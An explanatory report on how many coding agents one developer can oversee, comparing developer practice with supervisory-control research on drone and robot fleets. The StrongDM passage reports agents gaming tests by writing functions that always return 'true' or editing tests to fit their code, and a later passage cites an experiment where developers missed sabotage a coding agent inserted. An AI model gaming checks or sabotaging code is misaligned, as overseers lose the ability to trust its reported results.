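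A better test is whether the next change is harder to make. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (June 2026) gave agents a second task on a program where either a person or an agent had done the first. Across four benchmarks and four frontier models, agents more often did worse when they built on agent code, though this varied by model and type of task. Standard measures of maintainability, presumably including those that Agarwal and colleagues tracked, explained little of the difference. The clearest sign of it in the code was small differences in behaviour. For example, an agent's function might return an empty list where the human version reported an error, and pass its own tests but break something written later.

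That result may be biased. If the later tasks came from a project's real history, they were designed for the human version, which would put any other version at a disadvantage even if it was equally good. The experiment also covered only two changes in a row, and agents always made the second. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which human developers had no measurable penalty when they extended code written with AI help. So far, the evidence that inheriting agents' code causes harm is stronger for agents than for people, who are the ones reviewing it.

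*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) distinguishes between code that is awkward to build on and failing tests left for the next task, both of which an agent may leave behind. A team can find the failing tests by running them, but awkward code usually passes, so developers notice it only when they try to change it.

The loss of understanding is the least measured part of the problem. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls it cognitive debt, the gradual erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. She argues that nobody has ever needed to understand all of a large program, as long as the team together knows enough to change it safely. Developers build some of that knowledge when they write code or work through a colleague's, but they can accept an agent's code without building any.

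Practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) trace the problem partly to teams not recording the reasons for their decisions and partly to agents lacking the team's unwritten knowledge. Some propose regular audits of how well team members can explain a feature's purpose and design, but warn against using the scores to judge individuals. Lopopolo requires decisions to be recorded in the repository, which addresses the missing reasons, but he still lost track of which tools his team was using. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that studies of how well people understand particular pieces of LLM-assisted software remain rare. The low quiz scores in the small Vibe-GUIDE experiment are among the few direct measurements.

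### Osmani's answer: run fewer agents

If a developer's capacity for careful attention is fixed, the simplest response is to start only as many agents as they can check. Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes about AI coding, argues for this in *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026). He uses "orchestration tax" for the gap between what agents produce and what a person can properly merge. The phrase came out of a panel at Google's developer conference in May, where Richard Seroter told him that nobody could manage twenty agents in their head.

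Osmani's argument borrows from Amdahl's law. Under that law, the part of a computing job that can't be split among processors limits how much faster the job can run, however many processors there are. Osmani treats the developer's judgement as that part. If judgement makes up a fifth of the work on each change, eight agents could speed up the work at most 3.3 times, twenty agents 4.2 times, and any number of agents no more than five times. The real gain would be lower, because the law leaves out the effort a person needs to get back into each task after time away.

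From this he concludes that the number of agents should match the rate at which the developer can review, which for most people means a "low single digit". He says isolated tasks can go to background agents, but a strange bug or a design decision shouldn't run alongside another task of the same kind. He prefers to let finished work build up and then review several pieces in one sitting, and he has agents supply tests or screenshots so that he needn't check by hand what a machine can verify. He adds that it is sometimes best to close the laptop and think about one problem.

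The company study is the best evidence for this view. Reviewers whose load doubled still commented on about three pull requests a month, as one would expect if attention were fixed. Without a deliberate limit, they approved the extra changes without comment. Willison, who lands one significant change at a time, and Ronacher, who cut back, had independently reached much the same conclusion. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, had reported a similar estimate in October 2025. In *The rise of coding with parallel agents* (2025), Olga Kundzich, chief technology officer of the code-analysis company Moderne, put the limit at "a couple of parallel sessions".

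Even if a developer's hours of attention are fixed, better specifications and tests can reduce the attention each change needs. If they cut judgement from a fifth of the work to a tenth, the ceiling in the example rises from five to ten. Willison ran six plugin upgrades at once because he already knew what a good result looked like. Osmani's rule of matching the number of agents to review speed allows for this, but his low single-digit figure holds only for work that takes a lot of attention to check. He bases the figure on experience and reports no measurements.

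Running fewer agents doesn't guarantee careful review. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had one agent each and still missed most of the planted faults. The strongest evidence against Osmani's advice would be a trial in which a company let randomly chosen changes skip human review and found a year later that they had caused no more incidents and were no harder to change than reviewed ones. Companies that follow his advice would then be giving up output for no benefit. Nobody appears to have run such a trial, and the flat reversal rate at the firm He and colleagues studied is only weak evidence of how it might turn out.

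### StrongDM's answer: stop reading

StrongDM sells software that controls who may log in to a company's systems. In July 2025, three of its staff formed a team whose rules barred people from writing or reviewing code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes what they did instead. McCarthy is StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer and was one of the three.

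The team found ordinary tests unreliable early on. Agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. An agent that can edit the tests can also change them to match its code. So the team began to write scenarios, which describe something a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the repository. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back part of their data to check whether a model has really learned.

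A scenario might require that a new employee in the finance department get access to the finance spreadsheets within a minute and to nothing in engineering. The agents build the software from a specification, simulated users run through the scenario many times, and a model judges each attempt. Instead of a simple pass or fail, the team measures "satisfaction", the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user.

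To test at scale, StrongDM's AI team had agents build working imitations of the services its product connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking*, reports that the agents worked largely from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, checked them with the services' own widely used client libraries, since an imitation that works with those libraries probably behaves like the original. The team could then run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits, and could test failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

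People at StrongDM still decide what the system should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, saw the hidden scenarios as an imitation of an outside testing department, which is expensive but works well for conventional software. This is the strongest part of the case for StrongDM's approach, because reviewers miss faults, get tired and approve changes without comment, while a thousand simulated employees will test the login page as carefully on the last run as on the first. If the scenarios are good, reading speed no longer limits the number of agents. The reference tests behind Sumner's port of Bun played a similar role, although his agents had an existing program to copy and StrongDM's had to rely on what people thought to write down.

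That dependence is also the main objection. Scenarios can't test for situations nobody imagined, and attackers look for those. Satisfaction is a troubling measure for security software, since a product that let the wrong person in once in a thousand attempts could score 99.9%. A model judges the attempts, and agents built the imitated services, so the same misreading of a service's documentation could end up in both the product and the imitation used to test it. Scenarios also measure only behaviour, so they would not show the code becoming harder to change or the team forgetting how it works.

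Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the two rules invert how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. After a breach, a customer will want to know who decided the faulty code was safe, and if someone reviewed the code, there is at least a person who approved it.

The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens has room for improvement. Over twenty working days, that comes to $20,000 per engineer, more than twenty times what developers at He and colleagues' firm spent on Claude Code in April 2026. Willison said he found the approach far less interesting at such a price, and that the question became whether the products could earn enough to cover it.

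McCarthy doesn't report the number of faults, incidents or customer complaints, or compare the team's code with code that people had read. Outsiders could make part of that comparison, because StrongDM has published one of the team's programs, cxdb, which stores agents' conversation histories and has about 32,000 lines. It would be strong evidence against the method if an independent audit found serious faults that the scenarios had missed, or if there were signs that each new feature took the agents longer than the last. A clean audit would support the method, though a storage tool is an easier case than the access-control product the team set out to build.

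## What research on one operator and many machines found

Decades before coding agents existed, engineers were asking how many machines one person could look after. In February 1983, nine experts met in Florida to discuss how to study such work, and the Committee on Human Factors of the US National Research Council published a report on the meeting. They used the term supervisory control for work in which a person sets up an automatic process, checks on it and adjusts it now and then, while a computer does the moment-to-moment controlling. The term comes from a comparison with a manager, who gives staff general directions. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. The simplest example in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and stops the doors from closing.

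### Sheridan's five stages

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT researcher who chaired the meeting, divided the supervisor's work into five stages. Someone who uses a drone to inspect a pipeline would go through them like this:

1. Planning. She decides which stretch to inspect and what would count as damage.
2. Instructing. She gives the drone a route, a height and a speed.
3. Monitoring. She follows its progress and makes small corrections, such as slowing it down over a valve.
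4. Intervening. When the drone heads for a power line, she takes over from the automatic control.
5. Learning. She notes that the route ran too close to the power line and plans the next flight differently.

The stages repeat at different speeds. The operator makes small corrections constantly while monitoring, gives new instructions after an intervention less often, and changes her plans over longer periods as she learns.

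*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six functions instead of five, because it separates finding out that a machine has failed or finished from the rest of monitoring. The separation is useful when there are several machines, because a drone that stops while its operator is busy with another may hover for ten minutes, instead of losing the few seconds it would if she were looking at it.

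The committee expected one supervisor to oversee many automatic systems, and warned that that person could not be aware of everything happening in all of them. It gave no figure for how many systems one person could manage, and concluded that no single model of supervisory control was adequate yet.

### Fan-out

About twenty years later, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by the Brigham Young University computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, proposed a way to estimate the number. It starts with a simple robot that travels in the compass direction a person gives it until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The robot's neglect time is how long it can go without attention before its performance falls below a level the person considers acceptable. Its interaction time is how long the person must spend on it before it can carry on alone.

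Suppose a robot can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. Each cycle lasts 16 minutes, and the robot takes up a quarter of the person's time, so a person with nothing else to do can keep four robots going. She spends the first 4 minutes on robot A, the next 4 on B, then C, then D. When she finishes with D at minute 16, A has been alone for 12 minutes and needs attention again.

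In general, one robot takes up the interaction time divided by the whole cycle. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working, is 1 divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In the example, this gives 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4 robots. Three robots are working alone at any moment, and the extra 1 is the robot she is attending to.

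Either doubling the neglect time to 24 minutes or halving the interaction time to 2 would raise the fan-out to seven. But improving one of these times can make the other worse. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but accepts only instructions written in formal logic. If it could run for 30 minutes but took 15 minutes to instruct, one person could manage three, fewer than before. A higher fan-out also doesn't always mean more work done. If a robot travels at half speed, it takes twice as long to reach the next tree, so its neglect time doubles. The person could then run seven robots, but they would cover only as much ground as three and a half at full speed.

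Olsen and Goodrich divide a person's interaction with robots into four parts: choosing which robot to help, finding out its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. They compare choosing a robot to a guard watching security cameras. If the screen shows each camera in turn, the guard doesn't have to choose, but an intruder may pass while another camera is showing. If the guard sees all the cameras at once, choosing takes longer as their number grows. A system can also pick out the camera with the most movement, but on a windy night it will constantly show the guard waving trees.

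They suspect that the second part, which they call context acquisition, limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. The person has to remember or look up where the robot is, what surrounds it and what it was doing, and this takes more effort as the number of robots grows. Having the system choose the robot doesn't remove this work and may add to it, because the person doesn't know why the system picked that one.

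This part is also hard to time, because an observer can't tell whether someone staring at a screen is thinking about the robot or something else. Olsen and Goodrich therefore sometimes measure how many robots people keep busy and calculate the interaction effort from that. The result is useful for comparing two control screens, but it can't test the formula used to calculate it.

### Adding the time machines spend waiting

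In the schedule above, robot A needs help at the very moment the person finishes with D. In practice, two robots will sometimes need help at once, and sometimes the person won't notice that one has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both delays to the formula (a UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone):

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

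If a machine works alone for 12 minutes in each cycle, needs 4 minutes of the operator's attention, and waits 1 minute while she finishes with another machine and 1 more before she notices it, the fan-out is 12 ÷ (4 + 2) + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell say that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a queue will form whenever several machines have complex problems. Operators are slow to notice a waiting machine when they lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen. Either overload or boredom can cause this loss.

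Under the first formula, a person running four machines is also busy for all 16 minutes of every cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. With three machines and the added delays, she is busy for 12 minutes in every 18, or 67%.

The revised formula may overcorrect. When a machine waits because the operator is busy with another one, the formula counts that time twice, since it is already included in the other machine's interaction time. Waiting does waste the operator's time when she is free but hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as a conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles someone could control.

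### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that the machines are alike and independent. The arithmetic is easy to adjust for machines that differ. One that needs 5 minutes of attention after every 5 minutes of work takes up half a person's time, leaving room for two of the machines in the earlier example. But Olsen and Goodrich point out that the person must also switch between different ideas of what each machine can do, which lengthens every interaction. Dependent machines are harder to allow for. If two robots have to pass through the same doorway, one that gets stuck can stop the other, and both need help at once.

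The formulas also assume that a person's habits stay the same however many machines she has. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that users who distrust a robot step in earlier, which shortens its neglect time even though the robot hasn't changed. The formulas assume too that there is always enough work, but in a field with two targets a third robot adds nothing. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the model describes an operator who switches neatly from one robot to the next and never deals with a false alarm.

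### Four drones and four levels of automation

Before Cummings and Mitchell's study, operators in simulations had controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending partly on how automated the vehicles were. Cummings and Mitchell kept the number of drones at four and varied the automation to see how it affected the delays.

Twelve people, nine of them with piloting experience, supervised simulated drones on a mission to destroy air-defence targets. Each worked through two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The control software had four versions, and a different group of three people used each one. The first version showed the schedule as a table of text, and the second showed it as a timeline. The third also marked the moments when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested which target to postpone.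 The fourth and most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Delays in noticing a problem were by far the largest source of waiting. They averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for the interactions themselves. They made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The researchers counted a delay in noticing whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, which they judged mainly from mouse clicks. The true share may be lower, because an operator who had seen the problem and was thinking about it could be counted as not having noticed.

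When the researchers put the delays from the harder session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Automation limited the loss to 36% in the version that fired by itself, but some loss remained because operators still overlooked drones that needed a new plan.

More help from the software didn't always reduce waiting. In the harder session, drones waited longer in queues when the operator's software suggested postponements than when it showed only the plain timeline. Operators with the suggestions became absorbed in perfecting the future schedule and missed drones that needed help at the time. Each group had only three people, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure its size. Every operator had four drones, so the capacities are predictions, and the experiment didn't directly test what happens as the number of drones rises.

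### From two robots to eight

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. The robots had to fetch objects from a maze whose layout they discovered as they went, and any robot still inside when time ran out was lost. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. When a robot reached an object, the person had to find a named city on a map, a stand-in for identifying something in a video. The screen flagged robots that had arrived, needed a new task or were running out of time.

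People collected more objects as their teams grew to six robots, but no more with eight. With six, they collected only about three more than with two, though the larger teams went deeper into the maze for them. They lost clearly more robots with six than with four. People misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long the map task took, and sent too many robots into the maze near the end. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team had four to six robots, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. Someone with cheap robots and valuable objects would accept a few losses.

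People spent nearly the same time on each interaction, averaging about two seconds less with eight robots than with two. Neglect time was much longer with eight, because people with two robots had little else to do and kept correcting their routes, while people with eight let each robot run until it arrived. Robots in the larger teams also made longer trips. People with more robots were worse at picking the one that most needed help. The researchers estimated this by comparing people's choices with a simulated near-optimal order of service.

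These changes make it hard to measure one team and predict the best size for another. Crandall and Cummings tried four published methods on their own data, where the best size was four to six machines.

| Method of estimating fan-out | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Count how many robots are active on average | Rose with the size of the team measured; about 4 when that team had eight robots |
| Neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 | Rose almost in step with the size of the team measured; between 4 and 6 only for teams of six and eight |
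| The same formula with waiting time added | Similar for every team size, but too low |
| Model how well a robot performs with and without attention | 3 when measured on teams of two, four or eight; 5 on teams of six |

Counting active robots, the method in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, works only if people have more robots than they can use, since with two robots the count can't be higher than two. The last method, from Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, accounts for how much a robot achieves as well as how long it runs. Crandall and Cummings thought its estimates were perhaps the closest on average, though they were also low. The formula with waiting time gave low results, as expected if it counts some delays twice, but the experiment can't confirm that explanation.

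The simple formula seems to fail because people interrupt robots that would have been fine. When neglect time is measured on a team of two, it reflects the operator's spare time more than the robot's ability. Crandall and Cummings built a simulation that used the full range of recorded times instead of averages, along with people's habits in choosing robots. The simulation followed the general trend, but its predictions became less accurate the further the team size was from the one they had measured. The practical lesson for designers is to test people with roughly the number of machines they will actually have.

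### When the number keeps changing

Participants in both experiments had a fixed number of machines for each session. In the field, that number can change as robots fail, leave for other jobs or join halfway through. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people remain strained after a large swarm (a group of robots that coordinate among themselves) shrinks.

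The 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, whose size changed by at most two drones between clips. The other 18 watched swarms of 8 to 24, whose size could change by up to 16.

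After a small decrease in the number in the group, people tended to report a workload as high as, or higher than, when the number had stayed the same. After a small increase, they tended to report the same workload or a lower one. A group of 12 therefore felt harder to follow if there had just been 14 than if there had just been 10. When the number changed by eight or more, these differences disappeared, and accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change makes people start afresh. They describe the results for small changes as modest, and the participants weren't trained operators.

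The task was also very narrow. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could report a missing drone, and a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Citing earlier work, they argue that it is impractical to name one swarm size that people can manage, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

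The largest number of machines per operator in this research comes from field exercises that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded at Army training sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams (2023) studied the person commanding a mixed swarm of ground vehicles and drones. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from five components. The commander completed the missions. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that the estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. IEEE Spectrum reports overload 3% of the time in one particularly difficult exercise that lasted several days.

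People in the maze experiment did no better with eight robots than with six, and a commander can reach 100 vehicles only by directing them in groups or leaving most decisions to them. Under the fan-out formula, one person could look after 100 machines individually only if each ran alone for 99 times as long as it took to direct. Even at ten seconds of attention per machine, that is more than 16 minutes, and the person would have no time for anything else. Swarm designers aim for scale invariance, which means that the operator's job stays the same size as the swarm grows because she no longer handles each robot. If she orders one group of 20 vehicles to surround a building and another to search the street, she has only two groups to direct.

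Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still want access to individual robots, for example to find out what has gone wrong with one. Somebody has to deal with broken vehicles, but it need not be the commander. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same DARPA programme, which divided the work among five roles. The commander set the objectives and adjusted the plan but gave the swarm no direct orders. The operator tracked the situation, reported to the commander and recommended tactics. The other roles were a health engineer for the swarm, a field operations officer and field support staff. Adams's commander may have had different helpers, but a figure of 100 vehicles to one commander leaves out the other people who keep the vehicles running.

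### Staff per vehicle

Companies and armed forces usually care about how many people they need for a whole fleet. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and Crandall, 2007) describes military drones that often needed several operators each, and a military effort to have one operator control several drones instead. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that companies already use delivery drones in other countries, and that large-scale use will require one person to be responsible for many aircraft.

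A fleet's ratio of operators to vehicles differs from the number of vehicles each person watches, partly because staff can share vehicles. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025), by two NASA researchers, discusses an arrangement in which a team of *m* remote pilots jointly manages *N* aircraft. The pilots have to switch between aircraft and tasks, so a pilot may need to help an aircraft they have not dealt with before.

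A company with 30 delivery drones in the air and three pilots on duty has ten drones per pilot. If each pilot is assigned ten particular drones, she may know where all of them are going. If requests for help go to whichever pilot is free, each pilot could have to help any of the 30 but may be watching only one, or none. The company might employ 12 pilots to cover every shift, which makes two and a half drones per pilot, and fewer per employee if it counts the people who load and repair the drones. It could truthfully publish any of these ratios.

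Sharing also shortens the time a vehicle waits. Suppose requests arrive at random from a large fleet, take an average of 4 minutes each and keep every pilot busy 70% of the time. By the standard queueing formulas, the average wait is about 9 minutes with one pilot working alone and about 4 minutes with two pilots who share a queue. Two pilots together can therefore look after more than twice as many vehicles as one alone without a longer average wait, so the number of vehicles per pilot in a shared fleet will be higher than one pilot could manage alone.

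## How the developers' accounts compare with the fleet findings

Developers who attend to every session themselves mostly report running two to five at once, and several fleet experiments give similar numbers. People directing robots through a maze did best with four to six. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulation of combat drones that penalized fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. It predicted that two to four drones per person would be best, and that performance would fall significantly beyond about five.

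This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fleet figures vary so much that almost any number a developer gave would match one of them. In the nine experimental set-ups that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues collected, the number of vehicles per person ranged from 1 to 12. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, and thought the number depended heavily on the task. The 2014 paper's own experiments included some tasks where the benefit never levelled off.

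The two sets of numbers were also measured differently. In the maze, the experimenters set the team size and scored the result, so they could see that eight robots brought back no more than six did. Developers choose how many agents to run and judge for themselves when they have too many. Nobody has plotted their reviewed and merged work against the number of agents. As *GURU* (2026) notes, US civil rules let one person control only one small drone at a time without a waiver, but nothing stops a developer from starting a fiftieth agent.

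### Waiting and remembering

If the same things limit developers and fleet operators, the comparison is more useful than a match between numbers alone. Fleet researchers named two main delays, the time a machine waits for attention and the time the operator needs to recall its situation.

Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators and the developers at Microsoft Research both overlooked machines that were waiting for them. Machines also wait while a person deals with other machines. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of two Codex agents that have both paused with questions for the same person. If one could have found its answer in material it already had, its question may hold up the other, which does need the person. Queueing was a small part of the delay in the drone experiment. It may be a larger part for developers, who also have finished work waiting for review, but nobody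 has measured how much of their delay comes from queueing.

The second delay is harder to compare because the fleet researchers couldn't measure it. Cummings and Mitchell called it cognitive reorientation, the time an operator takes to regain the right mental picture of a problem after noticing it. A drone operator can look at a map, but someone overseeing AI agents has to read material that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as long, dense, quickly generated and spread across components that may change or disappear.

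Older research gives some idea of how long programmers take to resume work after an interruption. The blogger alexriosme's post *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale* summarises a study by Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber of more than 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. After an interruption, programmers typically took 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code again. Those interrupted while editing a method (a small unit of a program) resumed within a minute only 10% of the time. In 93% of sessions, programmers looked through other parts of the code before editing. The post also warns against the better-known figure of 23 minutes, which comes from a 2006 interview and which nobody has traced to a published paper.

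alexriosme then does a calculation. If each of five agents finishes a task every 20 minutes, one of them finishes every 4 minutes on average, so a developer who needs 10 to 15 minutes to get back into a task never gets there. This assumes that she responds to every notification at once and pays the full price each time. Choosing between two approaches that an agent has set out probably takes less recall than returning to a half-written method. Reviewing an unfamiliar change might take more, since the developer may never have had a mental picture of it to recover.

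In an experiment by Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan, which the post also summarises, people interrupted mid-task made twice as many errors as people interrupted between tasks. Unlike a drone heading for a threat, a coding agent can usually wait until the developer is between tasks. alexriosme therefore recommends turning off notifications, letting finished work collect in a queue, and reviewing results from the same part of the code together.

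Cherny's notifications and ParallelPilot's blinking cards are meant to do the opposite and get the person's attention sooner. That should shorten the agents' waiting but cause more interruptions. Yet when Long and colleagues asked the Microsoft participants to rate how much switching sessions disrupted their focus, the average fell from 4.50 to 2.69 out of seven when they had the dashboard. Perhaps glancing at a card that shows nothing urgent is less disruptive than opening each session to check. The test left out code review, though, where interruptions would probably do the most harm.

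### From sessions to tickets

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues found that one person could handle at most four or five vehicles when the software steered them and proposed actions for the person to approve. The maximum reached 8 to 12 only when the software went ahead unless the person vetoed it. A developer who approves each command in a terminal is working in the first way, and one who switches on automatic approval and watches is closer to the second. OpenAI's Symphony requires even less of the engineer, who writes a ticket and then has nothing to decide until the work is ready.

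OpenAI's output figures point in the same direction, but they count merged pull requests, not agents per engineer. *Plan or not* (2014), a small experiment with a search-and-rescue robot, estimated a fan-out of 1.66 when the robot couldn't plan for itself and 2.30 when it could, so planning for itself cut the robot's demand on the person's time from about 60% to about 43%. That gain is much smaller than the fivefold rise that some read into Symphony.

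The highest drone numbers came from missiles and other one-way weapons, which flew so fast that there was little time or fuel for a person to do more than set a goal. Operators could handle twelve partly because they could do so little for each one. An engineer can also do little for an agent working on a ticket, because there is no way to correct it halfway through.

Approval had advantages too. In one study that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues review, people controlling up to four drones performed better and understood the situation better when they had to approve each action than when they could only veto it. In another, operators grew so used to accepting the software's usually correct proposals that they attacked more things that weren't targets, an effect researchers call automation bias. Programmers seem prone to it too. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers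 in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor explicitly warned them.

A supervisor can also save attention by giving many machines the same order. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that sending one command to several robots in a swarm cuts the interaction time per robot and so raises fan-out. Willison did much the same when he gave one prompt to six agents that were upgrading six plugins. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues suggest that variety may limit operators more than the number of vehicles or tasks does, which fits Willison's account of being worn out by four agents on four different problems. An orchestrator that takes tickets from a board starts more agents without making the tickets more alike, so someone still has to review a series of unrelated changes.

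### Seven stages instead of five

Sheridan's five stages of supervision are planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether these stages fit developers who delegate to coding agents. They watched 19 developers, each with at least three years' experience, think aloud while working for about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects. Each developer then saw Sheridan's framework and drew a diagram of how they supervised, with whatever stages they thought it had.

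The researchers built a first version from eight sessions and revised it as they compared it with the other eleven. The final version has seven stages.

| Sheridan's stage | In Park and colleagues' framework | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan | The plan is in ordinary language, so it also serves as the first instruction |
| Instructing | Teach | Only corrections are left, usually as follow-up prompts |
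| Monitoring | Monitor, Wait and Review | Developers leave long runs alone, and judge the finished work separately |
| Intervening | Teach or Manual Fix | Developers either send the agent back or make the change themselves |
| Learning | Update Assets | Developers save what they learned in files that guide the agent next time |

**Wait** is a separate stage because participants distinguished watching an agent from leaving it to run. While an agent ran, one participant planned and started another task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. This stage makes it possible to run several agents at once. In terms of the fan-out formula, it is the only one of the seven stages that leaves the developer free while the agent works.

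Sheridan included **review** in monitoring, but participants treated it as a separate stage because a plan can't capture everything a developer wants, and the agent guesses at the rest. Developers often can't see those guesses until the work is finished. Review also takes more than one pass. For example, one participant first checked how many tests passed, then tried the feature by hand.

Participants made a **Manual Fix** when explaining a small correction could take longer than making it, or when they expected more prompting to be inefficient.

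**Update Assets** replaced learning because what a developer learns helps the agent only if it is written down where the agent will read it. The stage is optional, and it takes attention now to save some later. One developer, tired of repeating the same review comments, built a program that checks for those faults automatically. A fleet experiment with sessions of a few minutes has no room for this, since the operator has the same robots at the end as at the start. Lopopolo's team worked slowly for its first month and a half while it built its checks, and its experience shows how much this work can change the interaction time.

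Park and colleagues then looked for the same stages in 102 long Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, mostly in forums about Claude Code and Codex. They marked 1,114 relevant passages in the first 30 threads, of which a third (366) were about review, 73 about monitoring and 74 about waiting. The counts reflect what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The researchers had also picked the threads with the most passages about supervision.

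Some developers in these threads said careful planning reduced the supervision agents needed later, and one said it freed time to manage other agents. Others kept reading the agent's work because they wanted to keep understanding their own software. One periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent to keep a picture of the program in mind. The fan-out formula doesn't include this reason for reading the work, because it covers only the attention a machine needs.

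Park and colleagues caution that seeing Sheridan's framework first may have influenced the diagrams, although they told participants they needn't follow it. They didn't test whether any of the practices improves the result. Their framework follows a single task from start to finish, so it has no stage for deciding which of several waiting agents to deal with first.

### When review grows with the run

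The fan-out formula gives different results when review counts as interaction time. For example, a developer might spend 2 minutes instructing an agent, then review its work for a quarter as long as the agent ran. These numbers are invented for illustration, and no study has measured them.

After a 12-minute run, the review takes 3 minutes, and the agent needs 5 minutes of attention in a 17-minute cycle, so the fan-out is 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4. After a 60-minute run, the review takes 15 minutes, and the agent needs 17 minutes of attention in a 77-minute cycle, so the fan-out is 77 ÷ 17, or about 4.5.

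| Length of run | Attention per run | Fan-out | Fan-out if the developer skips review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.4 | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 17 minutes | 4.5 | 31 |
| 4 hours | 62 minutes | 4.9 | 121 |

The fan-out never exceeds 5, however long the run, because review alone takes up a fifth of each cycle. Osmani's example has the same limit because judgement makes up a fifth of the work on each change. If the agent had needed 5 minutes of attention regardless of how long it ran, as a robot might if it needed only a new destination, the fan-out for the 60-minute run would have been 13.

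So agents that work alone for longer help less than the fleet formula suggests. In this example, a run five times as long lets the developer use about one more agent. Making review quicker helps much more. If review took an eighth of the run instead of a quarter, the ceiling would rise to 9. Good tests, a precise specification or a reference program like Sumner's could all shorten review.

A quarter may be too optimistic. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. If agents wrote new code without a break and developers read every line, reading would take at least three and a half times as long as the run, and even a second agent would be too many. But agents spend much of a run reading files, running tests and replacing their own earlier attempts. At 20 to 40 lines a minute, a developer can read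 300 to 600 lines in fifteen minutes, and the pull requests from Lopopolo's team averaged more than 600.

Review time also doesn't closely follow run time. An agent may spend an hour hunting for a bug and then change three lines. A long run that builds a whole feature may take disproportionately long to review because the parts depend on one another. The figure of 5 is therefore only as reliable as the made-up quarter it is based on. There will still be some limit wherever review grows roughly in step with the work.

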